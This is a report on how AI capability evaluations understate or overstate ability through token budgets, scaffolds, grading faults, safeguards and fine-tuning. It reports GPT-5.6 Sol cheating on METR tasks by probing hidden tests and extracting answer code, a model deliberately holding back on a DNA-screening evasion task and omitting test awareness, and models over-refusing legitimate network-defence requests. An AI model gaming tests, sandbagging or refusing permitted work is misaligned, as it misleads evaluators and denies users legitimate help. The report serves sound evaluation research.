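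However, newer models need fewer tokens for a given task, so a fixed budget restricts them less. On tasks of average difficulty that they could solve, the newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest for capture-the-flag and about two thirds as many for TerminalBench. The understatement grows only if newer models also become able to solve harder tasks that need more tokens than the budget allows, which seems to have happened in hacking. Splitting a budget among several runs also helped newer models less than older ones on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

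AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best current models, this 80% time horizon is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the horizon's upward trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

But the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to an earlier post by AISI, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. The same post reported that two of the newest models solved nearly all of the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, which seems inconsistent with a horizon of 2 hours at that budget. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as saying that without the cap, "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate." The direction of the effect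 agrees with the slopes McFadyen and colleagues found, but its size is doubtful until AISI has longer tasks.

The experiment was also limited to one scaffold, models from two developers, and at most 100 tasks per benchmark. The hacking results support the claim best, but they come from earlier tests and lack the comparison without feedback. Another scaffold could raise the flat curves, and it could also reduce the gap by helping models finish sooner.

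### Two studies in which more budget often added little

In January 2026 a network of government institutes published a joint test of two openly available models, which it called Model E and Model F. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how the models did on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. Model E solved only about one in ten. Its success rate hardly changed when the testers doubled the token limit, even though the model had hit the original limit of 2.5 million tokens in roughly 81% of its failed attempts.

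Model E's runs on Cybench and an easier hacking test suggest why. In 29% of the runs, it issued exactly the same command at least three times in a row, and in 55% its reasoning in consecutive turns was nearly identical. It was using up tokens without getting closer to a solution. A model can therefore hit a limit without the limit being the cause of its failure. To find out whether the limit was the cause, an evaluator has to raise it and see whether the score changes.

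The result is narrow in scope. The testers only doubled the budget, whereas AISI's hacking experiments went up to 20 times as far. Both models were also weak at these tasks, and AISI had found that older models' scores level off early as the budget grows. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may behave differently. Their finding fits the view that the effect of a larger budget depends on the model, and counts against the idea that a larger budget always reveals more.

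Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found in *Beyond Success Rate* that spending more helped some stronger models more than others. They used completed runs on 39 Cybench challenges to calculate what each model would have scored if its runs had been cut off at $0.80 per challenge. They did the same for BOTS v1, a defensive test in which the model searches a hacked company's records to answer questions about the attack. The table shows how many points each model gained from spending beyond $0.80.

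| Model | Gain on Cybench (attack) | Gain on BOTS v1 (defence) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attackers more than defenders. On Cybench, the money pays for more experiments and more chances to recover from a false start. On BOTS v1, they argue, a model often spends it on further searches after it has already missed the important evidence. The first two rows fit this explanation, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence because it had already solved 91.5% of the Cybench challenges for less than $0.80 each and had little room to improve there. The zero for DeepSeek v4 Pro on Cybench is uninformative because the original runs had a limit of $0.75.

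They also ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on BOTS v1 a second time with the spending limit raised from $2.10 to $4.20, and its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%. With the higher spending limit, more attempts reached a second limit, 250 messages, at which the software stopped them. This happened in 8 of 93 attempts at $2.10 and 14 of 93 at $4.20.

Another weakness of BOTS v1 as a test of budgets is that it dates from 2017 and its questions and data are public. When Kassianik and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 only the questions and no tools, it still earned 50% of the points. Recalling an answer from training takes few tokens, which may be one reason this model's curve on BOTS v1 flattened so early.

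### When a long run gives a model room to cheat

A larger budget can also make a score too high. A model with many hours and many submissions can search for weaknesses in the test as well as solutions to the task. If it exploits a weakness, the marking program records a success, so the measured success rate rises with the number of tokens used even though the model has not solved the task.

METR encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its suite of software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same type of scaffold. In one task, it submitted intermediate answers with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests its final answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted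 hidden source code that described the expected answer. The first trick works only if the model can submit more than once, and both require more turns than a short run might allow.

METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
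|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three treatments measures the model's real ability. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with tasks it did not do. Counting them as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, but it may have cheated because that was quicker, so this treatment can produce false negatives. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

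METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR also believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats. If so, an evaluator could state the rules more clearly and repeat the affected tasks to find out whether the model can solve them without cheating.

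## What plain prompts, missing tools and default settings hide

A large token budget helps little if a model misinterprets the required answer format or can't run the program it writes. Coding tools and research assistants built on the same model often remove these obstacles by sending instructions and tools with each request. An evaluator can remove them the same way, one at a time.

### From a bare question to an agent

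The simplest way to improve the hypothetical evaluator's password tasks is a few-shot prompt. She puts three solved tasks before the real one, each with a program followed by only the input that works, and the model continues the pattern. The model's weights stay the same, but the examples show the answer format, so the model is less likely to wrap a correct input in an explanation that the script can't parse.

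Unclear instructions can greatly lower a model's score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and looked for faults in the tests. The CyberMetric prompt had a placeholder where the answer should go, which four models misread: one copied it, two returned mostly empty responses and one carried on writing the instructions. All four gave valid answers once the researchers deleted the placeholder. In SecEval, 927 of the 2,189 multiple-choice questions have several correct options, but the wording sometimes suggests there is only one. Eight models gave a single letter on 10% to 33% of these questions and got no credit, even when the letter was one of the correct options.

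With a few-shot prompt of this kind, the model still has to answer straight away. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do little to work out an answer that has to come first. If it writes intermediate steps first, it can read them back and build on them. An evaluator can request these steps in the prompt (chain-of-thought prompting) or switch on the model's reasoning mode if it has one. The model can then trace what the program does to its input and work backwards to an input that reveals the password.

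But written steps can lower a score if the marking software isn't set up to handle them. Berriche and colleagues compared zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts on a task about recognising attackers' techniques. A model's scores with its best and worst prompts differed by a median of 7 points and by as much as 40. The marking script reads only the last line of each response, so a model that names the right techniques in its reasoning but leaves them off that line gets no credit.

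A model that has to predict what a program will do can reason carefully and still get the wrong answer, because one slip in a long calculation is enough to spoil it. With a tool that runs code, the model gets the real output. The evaluator's model can now run the program on a candidate input and check whether the password appears. Similarly, a search engine supplies facts that were missing from the training data, and a file reader opens documents that the model otherwise couldn't see.

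If that input fails, the model needs the result to correct it. A scaffold passes back the output or error message, so the model can fix a mistyped command or abandon a bad idea. Some scaffolds also make the model write a plan before it acts, or prompt it separately to check the result.

### How a five-token limit produced a score of 0.3%

SecEval dates from 2023, and its script allows the model only five tokens per answer, enough for a few letters. Berriche and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any request with a limit below 16 tokens, so every request failed. The script then searched the error messages for answer letters, and accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. When the researchers raised the limit to 16 tokens, the score rose to 81.4%.

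The error was obvious in the raw responses, but someone who saw only the score could have concluded that GPT-5.4 knew almost nothing about computer security. Even 81.4% may be too low, since 16 tokens leave almost no room for reasoning.

Qwen3.6, an openly available model, had a similar problem on a benchmark called RedSage-Bench. The script stopped each response at the first line break, which came while the model was still reasoning. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish and removed its reasoning before marking, its score rose by 85.9 points. Understatement could grow this way as models change, because a script designed for one-line answers will cut off a model that reasons first. But the fault affected only one of the ten models, so it is little evidence of a trend.

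Faults in a test can also inflate scores. On one task, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000. Both were correct, and the script ignored the other 998, so it reported 100%. When Berriche and colleagues applied consistent prompts, limits and marking rules, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Some of their choices, such as whether to give partial credit, were debatable, so their corrected rankings aren't the only defensible ones.

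### The same models in three scaffolds

To measure what a scaffold contributes, a researcher has to keep the model and the tasks the same. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did this with five models. Three were from Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, in rising order of capability. The others were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that call for web browsing, file reading and reasoning in several steps. The test used 53 questions from the easiest of its three levels and 86 from the middle level. Each model had three attempts at every question in each of three scaffolds:

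- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. It is the default for GAIA in the testing package that Starace used.
- Planner-actor-rater gives the same model three roles. It writes a plan, carries it out with tools, then checks the answer and starts another round if something is wrong.
- Planner-then-executor makes the model write a full plan without tools. A fresh prompt then gives it the plan to carry out.

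Before running the test, Starace publicly registered a prediction that Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 would show smaller gaps between their best and worst scaffolds than Haiku and Sonnet would. If understatement grew with capability, one would expect the opposite.

At the easiest level, the gap shrank across the Anthropic models as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Gemini's gap was 6 points and GPT-5.5's was 4. The table shows the middle-level scores in percent and the gaps in percentage points. Starace calculated the gaps from unrounded scores.

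| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap between best and worst | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

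An evaluator who used the default scaffold would have scored Opus at 56%, although it could reach 84%. Opus also had the largest gap of the five, so Starace rejected the prediction and concluded that the elicitation gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

That wording is suitably cautious, because the size of Opus's gap depends on how the runs ended by a software fault are counted. Anthropic's interface began returning an error code that its own software library couldn't read, which ended 314 runs, all with Anthropic models in the two planning scaffolds. The table excludes those runs, which assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest. They may well have been harder than average, since the fault occurred after the software had trimmed web addresses from the record of a run. If they count as failures, Opus's gap falls to 14 points, below Haiku's 20.

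The scaffolds also came with different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. An evaluator who wants to know what the default set-up hides may not care whether the loop or the tools made the difference, but it matters for Starace's prediction, which was about scaffolds. The cleanest test of that prediction compares the two planning scaffolds, because they had the same tools. The last column shows that the gap between them fell from 26 points for Haiku to 1 for Opus, so the results for the Anthropic models agree with the prediction. Gemini is an exception, with a gap of 11 points despite being one of the stronger models.

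The study therefore doesn't settle whether better models have larger or smaller gaps. It also can't show whether gaps change over time, because all five models were current when Starace tested them. At the easiest level, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 all scored about 80% to 85% with most scaffolds, which left little room for a gap.

It does show that the best scaffold differs from model to model. Planner-then-executor was the best choice for Gemini and GPT-5.5 and the worst for Haiku, which did better in the simple default loop. It was also hard to predict where a scaffold would help. Starace expected planner-then-executor to do especially well on questions with attached documents, but it did so for only one of the five models, at one level, and that result disappeared once the faulty runs were left out. However, only 16 questions had attached documents.

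A better scaffold doesn't have to cost more. At the middle level, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt on average, compared with about 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. Gemini with planner-then-executor had the highest score and the lowest cost, at $0.23 per correct answer.

The planning scaffolds also seemed better at recovering from errors. Of the middle-level attempts where a tool call failed, 38% still ended in a correct answer with ReAct, compared with 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. This difference did not appear at the easiest level, and some of it may reflect ReAct's lower overall scores.

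Starace had planned to turn on the models' reasoning modes but left them off to control costs. The written plan may have provided some of the benefit of a reasoning mode, in which case the gaps would be smaller with reasoning on.

### Scaffolds written by stronger models

Starace's scaffolds would work on almost any task. A scaffold designed for a particular test can raise the score much further, but it is then harder to tell how much of the score reflects the model's ability and how much reflects that of the scaffold's designers.

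In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, write scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. A typical question might ask where Anna thinks Ben will look for a ball that someone moved while he was out of the room. Each builder model received 195 sample questions with answers and could use them to test and revise its scaffold any number of times. A person then ran the finished scaffold on a test set of 3,900 questions.

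The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 49% to 91%, and all the builder models produced improvements. Most of the gain came from three techniques:

- The scaffold handed unreliable parts of the reasoning to ordinary code, which gives the same result every time.
- It sorted questions by benchmark and type, so that each could have its own procedure.
- It forced answers into the required format.

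Making GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer or sampling more answers contributed less.

Strict formatting removes an obstacle that has nothing to do with theory of mind, so any gain from it is a fair correction to the 49%. A gain from code that solves the problem may not be. On the BigToM benchmark, the best scaffolds found rules that gave the answers. Their success shows that the questions are predictable, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4-mini can work out what a character believes. Qian and colleagues argue that on the other three benchmarks the scaffolds did make the reasoning easier for the model. Errors remained on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, and on some that required inferring a goal from someone's actions.

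The 91% fairly measures what a company could achieve by running GPT-5.4-mini inside this scaffold. It is a doubtful measure of the model's hidden ability, because a stronger model designed the method and ordinary code carried out part of it. An evaluator can check how much the model contributes by replacing it with an even weaker one. If the score hardly changes, the scaffold accounts for most of it.

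GPT-5.4-mini gained more from these scaffolds than Gemini 3.5 Flash, the other model that Qian and colleagues tried to improve. Gemini 3.5 Flash started from a higher score, so it may have gained less because better models need less help or because it had less room to improve.

### How common thin testing is

The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full texts on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on, as did 2.2% of abstracts. About 72% of full texts described how the researchers had prompted the model, but of the full texts that tested a model able to use tools, only 5.6% reported whether it had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied. The share was higher among papers from 2026, at 3%.

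Researchers may have given a model tools without mentioning them in the paper, and the audit reran no tests, so these figures measure poor reporting and can't show how much of the testing was poor. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract the details behind the figures from the quarter of the 18,574 papers whose full text they could obtain and read by machine.

Their headline result is that the best model tested in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the best model available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In the first quarter of 2026, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was still the model that most often appeared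 as the best one tested in a paper.

The estimated gap depends partly on guesswork, because fewer than one in five full texts give test dates. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. The 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index had a median gap of only 3.52 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor call the mismatch between the systems a paper tests and those its readers have in mind the "publication elicitation gap", a term that is easy to confuse with "elicitation gap". The 10.45 points measure how far the tested models were behind the best ones, not how well they were tested. A paper would have a gap of zero if its researchers sent bare questions to the newest model, and a large gap if they tested GPT-4 with excellent prompts and tools. The median's growth of about 4 points a year means that researchers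 fell further behind new releases. It isn't evidence that default tests hide more of what each new model can do.

An illustration in the same audit mixes the two problems. It applies nine successive downgrades, such as removing reasoning and tools, to lower Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 80.8% to 9.9%. Three of the downgrades use published results, but each also switches to an older model. The other six are estimates. Pimpale and colleagues (2025), whose results Starace cites, provide a cleaner example because they kept the model fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems with basic elicitation and 62.2% with better elicitation.

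Gringras and Salahshoor also cite METR's 2024 study as evidence that elicitation matters much more than the choice of model version. But the large gain in that study came from OpenAI's further training of GPT-4, not from METR's prompts and tools, so it is poor evidence that outsiders can usually find large gains by changing the set-up.

To improve reporting, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers the exact model version, the dates of the tests, reasoning settings, tools, scaffold, prompts and the number of runs per question. They suggest that journals reject any paper that omits one of three essentials:

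- the exact model version;
- whether the paper's claims are about the best available models or a particular class of model;
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option.

They estimate that this would take about two sentences in most papers. A paper could satisfy the checklist and still test a model with one bare question and no tools, but readers would at least know how to interpret the score.

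Berriche and colleagues also recommend that benchmark developers publish the marking code and the share of invalid responses, and that evaluators keep the raw outputs. An accurate count would have shown that 100% of GPT-5.4's responses on SecEval were invalid.

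## How the customer version differs from the underlying model

The developer runs software between an evaluator's account and the model. This software can add instructions to her request, block it or send it to a different model. She can change her own prompts, tools and budget, but she has much less control over this software.

### The path of a request

When the hypothetical evaluator sends one of her password tasks to a commercial service, the service may first add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before her request. Some developers put safety rules there. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt included a refusal policy. If the developer hides these instructions, the evaluator can't tell whether they caused a refusal. Charnock and colleagues note that seeing the system prompt can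 help evaluators distinguish a safety rule from a lack of ability.

Smaller AI systems called classifiers also check the request for forbidden subjects. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, screens for hacking in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A detector monitors the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

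When a request is blocked, the result depends on how the evaluator connects to the model. According to Anthropic, its apps switch to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and notify the user. The API by default returns no answer and gives a reason. A careless tester can miss both the substitution and the refusal. The API returns a blocked request with the usual code for success and records the refusal in a separate field, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, so a script that checks only for error codes would mark the missing answer wrong. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a log but not in the answer, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

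Classifiers can also interrupt a long task. In Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 they check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so an agent may trigger one by opening the wrong web page. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of the company's biology benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case it had run four commands. The evaluator would have to read the record of a run to see this, because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show it.

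A request that gets past the classifiers may still fail because the developer trained the model to decline it. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates system-level refusals, where the service returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it won't help. An evaluator who gets the classifiers switched off will still face the trained refusals.

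Explaining her purpose won't reliably prevent these refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 real examples from a student network-defence competition. Models refused 43.8% of requests to help make systems harder to attack, and they refused more often when the user said the work was authorised.

An output classifier may stop the model's answer partway through. If the service doesn't report why the answer ended, the evaluator may think it reached the length limit she set. Services may also hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary. That doesn't change the score, but it removes evidence about why a task failed.

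Rate limits are easier to notice, because the service normally rejects the extra requests with an error. They still reduce the number of attempts a tester can make, and a badly written script may count each rejected request as a wrong answer.

The product can also change during a test while its name stays the same. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch and now go to Opus 5. An evaluator who ran half her biology questions in June and half in late August could get different scores from the same weights. Anthropic announced these changes. She might detect an unannounced change by repeating a fixed set of questions at intervals, although a small one would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

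### Refusal, partial answer or inability

The evaluator's script scores a model zero on a password task if the model declines, explains the flaw in general terms without giving a working input, or gives an input that doesn't work.

Outright refusals are the easiest of these to find. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for hacking tasks, reruns refused tasks and doesn't count the refusals as failures of ability. It found only 6 refusals in 648 runs of the stages that involve writing attack code, and took this as a sign that the remaining failures were genuine attempts. But it counted a response as a refusal only when the model clearly made no attempt, so a deliberately weak attempt would have been marked incorrect.

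Some developers now train models to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method that rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can, where older methods taught it to refuse. Human reviewers rated a model trained this way at least as safe as one trained to refuse, and more helpful. This is better for most users, but it makes evaluation harder because evaluators can miss an incomplete answer more easily than a refusal.

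Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that, without notifying the user, weakened answers to requests about building advanced language models. According to the original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, the methods included rewriting the prompt, steering the model's internal activations and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it decided to make the safeguard visible (Fortune, 2026). Two days after launch, it revised the system card to describe a visible hand-over to an Opus model.

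Despite the 0.03% figure, the safeguard might have affected most of a test of whether Fable 5 could speed up AI development. The evaluator would have seen poor answers, with nothing to indicate that the model could do better.

Refusal counts give an evaluator a range for what the model might have scored. The hypothetical evaluator had 12 correct answers and 20 refusals on 100 tasks. Her score is 12% if she counts the refusals as failures and 15% if she leaves them out. If the model could have solved every task it refused, the score would be 32%. If she leaves the refusals out, she is assuming that the refused tasks were about as difficult as the rest, which she can't check from the refusals themselves.

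Charnock and colleagues point out that the raw reasoning text can show which failures were deliberate. Anthropic found an example when it asked a version of Claude Mythos 5 to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus without alerting the companies that screen DNA orders. In two transcripts, the model's reasoning indicated that it did not intend to try very hard to evade the screening. A grader who saw only the design might have concluded that the model lacked the ability to do so.

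However, Anthropic doubts that this made the answers worse. Designs that evade screening better are harder to assemble, and models make similar compromises when they are only trying to complete the task. So the reasoning can reveal an intention to hold back without showing how much that intention affected the score. The reasoning can also leave things out, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness of being tested.

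Developers train helpful-only models to answer any request, including harmful ones, so these models give more direct evidence of ability than the customer version does. If a helpful-only model solves a task that the customer version refused, the refusal was hiding an ability. If it makes a full attempt and fails, the evaluator has better evidence that the ability is missing.

### One model with and without its safeguards

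Anthropic released the same weights in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that route flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is available to vetted partners without the classifiers for their field. Anthropic tested both versions, and the table shows their scores in percent, with Opus 4.8 for comparison.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 (without the classifiers) | Fable 5 (with them) | Opus 4.8 |
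|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer's graphical interface) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

The classifiers barely affected performance on ordinary software work. On Terminal-Bench, however, they moved 20.9% of attempts to Opus 4.8 partway through, and the score was 3.7 points lower. If the flagged tasks had been typical, switching a fifth of attempts to a model that scores about 5 points lower would have reduced the score by only about 1 point. Opus 4.8 may have been especially weak on the flagged tasks, or the change of model may have disrupted the work. Some of the difference may also be chance, since the benchmark has only 89 tasks.

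The classifiers made far more difference on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of the 16 milestones per attempt, and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. When Anthropic applied Fable 5's classifiers, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic therefore published no hacking scores for Fable 5 and concluded that it would perform almost the same as Opus 4.8. On that estimate, a test of the customer version would have produced about half the underlying model's score.

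Outside testers had to decide how to score the answers that Opus 4.8 gave in Fable 5's place. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the score was 93.18% with the Opus 4.8 answers included and 55.56% with every refusal counted as a failure. A reader who saw only the lower score would have thought Fable 5 was poor at science, when most of its failures were refusals. The higher score is close to the 94.1% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 without safeguards, but only because Opus 4.8 is also good at these questions.

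Including the fallback model's answers doesn't solve the problem on harder tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in the SRE Bench test. The score was 22.90% with those tasks graded normally and 10.69% with all 195 counted as failures. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. None of the three percentages measures how Fable 5.1 would have scored on the whole test without classifiers, because the flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

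Reporting the fallback rate at least lets readers know that a score includes another model's answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded that Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of the tasks used to calculate Fable 5's overall index score, mostly on scientific questions.

The part of the elicitation gap caused by safeguards could well grow as models improve. Anthropic added the new hacking classifiers because Mythos 5 performed so strongly on hacking tests. If developers generally put stronger safeguards on more capable models, customer-style tests will miss more of these models' most dangerous abilities. The effect should be much smaller in other subjects, where better classifiers could reduce it by blocking fewer harmless requests.

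Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5 measures only the effect of the classifiers and the fallback. Both versions keep their refusal training, so the comparison can't show how much capability that training hides.

### How OpenAI gives outside testers fewer safeguards

According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI's default is to give outside testers models that it intends to release. It gives them deeper access than the customer version allows when it judges that an evaluation needs it.

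Organisations that tested GPT-5 on hacking and biology used versions with and without safety mitigations to examine its underlying abilities. Several others could read the model's reasoning, because signs of deliberate underperformance may appear only there. For both GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also invited specialists to try a helpful-only model on their own biological scenarios. They judged how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

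OpenAI's account supports the case for testing without safeguards, but it gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much capability the safeguards had hidden. It also doesn't make clear which mitigations OpenAI removed for the hacking and biology tests. Turning off the classifiers would still leave trained refusals, which testers might avoid with a helpful-only model. Outside testers need OpenAI's review and approval before they can publish findings on unreleased models.

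Testing without safeguards also carries risks, so evaluators need other ways to contain the model. OpenAI later reported an incident during a hacking evaluation that AISI ran with internet access and no classifiers to imitate real attack conditions.

### When the product is the right thing to test

Members of the public can't switch off Fable 5's classifiers, so the customer version is the right one to test when measuring what they can do with the product today. A score for Mythos 5 would be misleading for that purpose because, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out, measurements taken without the classifiers describe a version the public can't use.

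This objection is correct for many purposes. A biologist choosing a research assistant needs to know how often Fable 5 will refuse her questions, and Anthropic advises against using it for professional biology research. A government may want to know whether the release of Fable 5 has made criminals better at hacking. Testing the product is also the only way to find out whether the safeguards work.

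A single straightforward request per task is a poor test even of the customer version, because some users will keep trying or look for a way around the classifiers. Anthropic's testers and outsiders tried to break Fable 5's hacking safeguards, and Anthropic concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible.

A product test can also give false reassurance in several situations:

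- Someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them. The classifiers are separate software, so whoever has the weights can run the model without them. Anthropic thinks that a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt.
- Customers fine-tune the model. Some services let them train it further on their own data, which may weaken its refusals or make it better at the task.
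- A safeguard fails after release. Anyone who learns of a successful way around it may gain access to abilities that the product test never measured. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that reports only results with safeguards on can make its system look less dangerous than it would be in that case.
- The developer uses the model itself. Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively in its own daily work, and selected partners have access to it too.

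The customer version is also the wrong one to test when a developer is deciding which safeguards the model needs. If Anthropic had tested only Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the classifiers would have blocked nearly every attempt, and the score would have been similar to Opus 4.8's. Someone could then have argued that the model was too weak at hacking to need the classifiers, but removing them would have given customers access to the hacking ability that the classifiers had blocked during the test.

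### What a helpful-only model leaves open

The training that removes refusals may also affect other abilities. For some of its biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5. It expected this version's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's but did not compare the two directly. An evaluator could partly check this by giving both versions harmless questions from the same field. A lower score for the helpful-only version would suggest that removing refusals had somewhat reduced its abilities, or that the earlier version was weaker to begin with.

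Some reluctance may also remain. Anthropic had another of its models look for refusals and signs of deliberate underperformance in 2,440 test transcripts, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version. A researcher then read the nine that scored above a threshold. They included the two in which the model held back on evading DNA screening, and six in which the helpful-only version considered refusing but went ahead. Anthropic judged that this probably had little effect on its conclusions. Because the check relied on a model to flag transcripts, it could have missed reluctance that didn't show in the text.

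A model that doesn't refuse dangerous tasks may still have had little training on them. Developers train models extensively on ordinary programming, but have good reason not to train them to design weapons. A helpful-only model therefore attempts weapons design with whatever skills it acquired from other training. A thief with the weights could train it on the task itself, so a low helpful-only score doesn't show how well the model would do after that training.

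Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, to estimate the worst that someone could do with it in areas such as biology and hacking. Few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure to repeat the work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results, and changed the training process in response to their comments.

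## How task-specific fine-tuning brings out abilities

OpenAI used fine-tuning to measure gpt-oss. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrow set of tasks. Unlike better prompts, tools and budgets, it changes the model's weights, so it can produce scores that those methods don't reach.

### Training on some tasks and testing on others

Suppose the hypothetical evaluator gets permission to fine-tune the model on her password tasks. She randomly assigns 50 of the 100 tasks to training, 10 to choosing settings such as the length of training, and 40 to the final test. With the best prompt and tools she has found, the original model solves 5 of the 40 test tasks (12.5%). After fine-tuning, it solves 16 of them (40%). The estimated gain of 27.5 points is imprecise because there are so few test tasks. If 12 tasks went from failure to success and one went the other way, the 95% confidence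 interval runs from about 12 to 43 points.

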